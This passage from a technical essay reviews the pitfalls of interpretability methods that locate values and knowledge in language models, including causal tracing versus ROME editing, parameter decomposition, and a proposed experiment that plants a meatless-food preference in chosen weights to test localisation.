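The re-forming test needs a baseline, because any model can relearn a value if someone trains it to. The fair baseline is a model that never had the value, which is what Shilov and colleagues used to judge whether biology knowledge had really been removed.

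Each test also depends on finding the right part in the first place, and the methods for doing so can mislead in several ways.

### Information the model doesn't use

Probes can mislead by reading information that no later layer relies on, and high activity can mislead too. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) describes a part of a small language model that responds to most forms of the verb "to be". It responds strongly to both "she is" and "there is", but it usually affects the output only after words such as "it" or "there", because it helps the model look back for those words.

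The control is to remove the directions the probe uses and test whether this changes the model's choices more than removing random directions of the same size does. When the probe is for a value, the test has to use choices the model makes in response to ordinary requests.

### The best place to edit

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether someone who wants to change a piece of knowledge should find where the network stores it and edit it there. They used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with six billion weights.

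The researchers located each fact by causal tracing. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model assigned "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the tokens for "The Space Needle" reduced this to 0.001. The researchers then restored the original activations a few layers at a time. Layers whose restoration raised the probability of "Seattle" again presumably carried the fact.

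They also used an editing method called ROME to write a false answer into the MLP weights of one layer, and compared its success with the tracing results for that layer. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits, the correlation between the two was −0.13. Across layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. ROME worked well in early and middle layers even for facts that tracing located in much later layers.

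Suppose, for example, that layer 18 adds 3 to the score for Seattle. An edit at layer 6 that adds 10 to the score for Rome will change the answer from Seattle to Rome, because the residual stream sums both contributions, but the knowledge about Seattle is still at layer 18. Editing a value this way would likewise hide it without removing it.

Hase and colleagues tried to restore the link between tracing results and editing success by changing the editing task. When they edited the model to give the correct answer despite the noise, a task that closely matches what tracing measures, success was related to the tracing results. But the choice of layer still predicted success far better.

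Later results are more mixed. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) proposed choosing components by their role in looking up a fact, since editing components chosen for their effect on the output may leave the fact extractable in other ways. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, the correlation between tracing results and the success of edits was 0.98 in one such model, LLaDA, but 0.33 in another, Dream. Three localisation methods agreed in both models, so agreement doesn't guarantee that the methods have found the best place to edit.

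The control is to make the same edit in many places, including some that the localisation method ruled out, and report whether the edit worked better in the place the method identified. Ma and colleagues did a limited version of this by comparing value heads with random heads.

### Parts that cover for one another

If two sets of heads can each produce the dinner model's lean, a researcher who deletes them one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither matters. The opposite error can occur when two parts cancel each other out, because deleting either one alone changes the output but deleting both does not.

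The control is to remove parts together as well as separately. Braun and colleagues give an example in which two parts help their model close an angle bracket. The intact model gave the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. The probability fell to 0.158 without the first part, 0.243 without the second, and 0.046 without both.

Changes in raw probability are hard to add up, so it helps to convert the probabilities to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The first removal lowers the log-odds by 1.86, the second by 1.32, and both together by 3.22. The separate drops sum to 3.19, almost the same as the joint drop, so there is no sign that either part compensates for the loss of the other. If one did, the joint drop would be much larger than the sum.

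Testing every combination of parts is impossible in practice. The attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B form 523,776 pairs, before counting larger groups. Braun and colleagues instead use an optimiser to search for the combination of supposedly irrelevant parts whose removal does the most damage.

This search can expose gaps in explanations that look complete. In one case, six parts of the model were enough to continue "The princess lost" with "her" at a probability of 0.895, higher than the whole model's 0.586. But when the optimiser could switch the other parts on and off, it pushed the probability below 0.0005. An explanation that better withstood the search needed 150 parts, and even then the probability fell to 0.443. A few heads that seem to contain a model's honesty could fail in the same way.

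### Routes that ordinary inputs never use

An intervention can also create an effect that the model never produces by itself. Suppose a component of the dinner model outputs two numbers, x and y. x is 2 for users who have said they are vegetarian and 0 for everyone else, but no later layer uses it. Later layers recommend lentils whenever y is above 0.5, but y is 0 on every ordinary input.

A researcher looks for the direction in which copying activity from a vegetarian's request into someone else's has the largest effect, and finds the diagonal between x and y. Copying only the diagonal part of the change from (0, 0) to (2, 0) gives (1, 1), so y rises to 1 and the model recommends lentils. The researcher wrongly concludes that the model stores users' diets on the diagonal and acts on them. The model ignores the stored information, and the intervention has activated a dormant route.

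As a control, researchers can copy the component's whole output, which here gives (2, 0) and has no effect. They can also check whether the edited activations fall in the range that real inputs produce. The activation (1, 1) falls outside it.

Networks do contain many connections that could serve as such routes. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, from Transformer Circuits Thread, rewrote a one-layer transformer as about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" to a next token was to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other connections normally outweigh it. Removing the least effective 70% of all connections raised the model's prediction error by only 0.01 nats. These connections do almost nothing on real text, but an intervention that sets activations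 to unusual values might give some of them a larger effect.

### Taking the weights apart

Most of these problems arise because researchers measure activations and then draw conclusions about weights. Parameter decomposition works on the weights directly. Braun and colleagues' version, developed at the interpretability company Goodfire, splits each weight matrix W into a sum of very simple matrices:

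W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + remainder

Each term reads the activations along one direction, v, and writes its result along another, u. Training looks for terms that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible mattering for any one input. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* gives the example of the fact that Paris is the capital of France. If a network stores this fact in separate terms, deleting those terms should not change its answer to a prompt about the colour of the sky. A second network learns to predict which terms matter for each input, and the optimiser described above looks for cases where those predictions are wrong.

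The researchers applied this to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. They allowed for 38,912 terms across 24 matrices, but only about 10,000 were used, and about 205 mattered for a typical token. Many had a recognisable role, such as detecting opening brackets. Terms in the attention layers usually spanned several heads, which suggests that studying whole heads could miss how the computation is actually divided.

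The decomposition is still incomplete. With all its terms switched on, it predicted text as well as the original model had after 82% of its training. With only the terms that mattered for each input, it did as well as the original model had after 8% to 12%. The optimiser could also still break it, shifting the model's predictions by a KL divergence (where 0 means no change) of 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 40.2 after 320. Braun and colleagues don't think complete resistance would be desirable, but they expect much more resistance is achievable.

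They also used the method to edit the model by hand. They changed what one term writes when it responds to the eyes of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", so that the model completed emoticons with a surprised "o". A LoRA trained on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. One trained on 10 examples did less damage to the surrounding text but more elsewhere. The researchers say they picked this task because a few terms seemed to deal only with emoticons. A value might have no such terms, since it has to influence replies on many subjects.

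How far the approach scales is uncertain. The October edition of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) still lists larger models as future work. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) use a related method on Qwen3-8B, which is about 120 times larger than the model in the first paper. Their method ties each piece of a weight matrix to the activation features it reads or writes, and trains the piece on a signal measured at that matrix. They used the method to trace known language circuits, not values.

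Braun and colleagues suggest two uses of decomposition that need less computation and would suit research on values. One decomposes the model only for a chosen subset of inputs, and the other decomposes only the weight change that fine-tuning produced. For a model that became reckless after training on bad medical advice, the second would show whether a few simple terms account for the recklessness. In Nadaf's experiments, clearing a subspace from the weights did not remove the recklessness.

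### Planting a value

Researchers cannot validate a localisation method on a network whose true structure is unknown. Comparing it with another method shows only whether the two agree. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by deciding where a model would store something before the model learned it.

They continued training two OLMo models, with one and seven billion weights, on ordinary text mixed with details of invented people, such as email addresses and birthplaces. They divided 1,200 people into six groups and assigned each group a random 5% of the trainable weights. Text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, which is a fine-grained form of gradient routing. The models' general abilities stayed close to those of the original models.

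The researchers then used existing methods to make the models forget half of the groups, and scored whether each method had changed the right weights. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, although the model's output suggested that it had forgotten them almost as well as it did with a method that was given the right weights. The method given the right weights scored 0.915, as expected, because it could change only those weights. After further training on other people's details, the model edited with that method also leaked the fewest forgotten email addresses, but for numerical details the method did no better than the best existing one.

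Nobody appears to have done this with a value. The design carries over fairly directly, with the dinner model's lean towards meatless food in place of the invented people:

1. The experimenters write conversations in which an assistant leans towards meatless dishes without being asked, in settings such as weeknight dinners and restaurant choices. They keep back other settings entirely, such as a hospital canteen or a camping trip.
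2. They add recipes and facts about meat to every model's training, with all weights free to learn from them. Otherwise the chosen weights might hold the knowledge as well as the preference.
3. They train four models from the same starting weights, with the same ordinary text in the same order. In the confined model, the meatless conversations can change only a chosen 5% of the weights. In the free model, they can change any weight. A neutral model sees the same requests with balanced recommendations, and a thrifty model learns to prefer cheap dishes.
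4. They check that the confined and free models lean equally strongly, including in the settings they kept back. A lean that appears only in the training settings is a habit and not yet a value.
5. A second team, which doesn't know which model is which, names the 5% of weights that it thinks hold the lean in each.

The experimenters should repeat this with several random seeds. They should also try confining the value to whole heads and neurons as well as to scattered weights, because many methods can search only for whole components.

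The dispute is about the free model. Testing the second team's method on the confined model shows whether it can find a part when there is one.

| Finds the chosen weights in the confined model | Finds a removable part in the free model | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Ordinary training left a separable part |
| Yes | No | The value is spread out, or sits in a form that the method can't detect |
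| No | No | The method is too weak to say anything about the free model |
| No | Yes | The value may have formed outside the chosen weights, or the method has found something else |

Suppose the neutral model recommends meatless dishes 30% of the time, the other two planted models do so 80% of the time, and all three score 90% on a recipe test. To remove the named part from the free model, the experimenters replace those weights with the neutral model's. If the rate of meatless recommendations drops to about 30% in every setting and the recipe score stays near 90%, that favours a separable part. If the rate drops on weeknights but stays at 80% for the canteen, that favours shards. If the recipe score falls to 60%, that would mean the preference and the knowledge share weights. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) supports comparing models in this way.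 When the data and removal methods were the same, models whose representations overlapped less lost less of what they were meant to keep.

The transplant reverses the operation by copying the named weights from the free model into the neutral one. A 75% lean in the neutral model would favour the view that the values sit in a separable part, while a 35% lean would favour the view that they are spread through the network. Failure in a model with different pretraining would be weak evidence, because preferences transferred poorly between such models even in the subliminal learning experiments.

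To test whether the value re-forms, the experimenters train the edited free model on meatless conversations and count how many it needs to regain its lean. If the neutral model needs 5,000, an edited model that also needs about 5,000 had lost the value, while one that needs only 200 still had most of it.

In the replacement test, the second team tries to make the free model prefer cheap dishes by changing only the named part. If the edited model matches the thrifty model in every setting, including those the team never saw, the network had something close to the goal slot that Wentworth describes. If it instead picks the cheapest of several meatless dishes, that would support Shah's objection that the old goal also shapes which options come up.

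To test prediction, the second team uses the named part to forecast what the free model will recommend in the held-out settings. A rival forecast uses only the model's past recommendations. If the two are equally accurate, finding the part has not improved prediction, as a behavioural view would expect.

The case for building values in depends on two tests of the confined model. First, it should match the free model in lean and ability, since a module that makes the model worse at cooking isn't worth using. The experimenters then train it further on ordinary conversations, letting all the weights change, and replace the chosen weights with the neutral model's. If the lean drops to 30%, the value stayed where the designers put it. If it stays at 60%, the rest of the network has learned the value too, and designers would have to keep the restriction through every later round of training.
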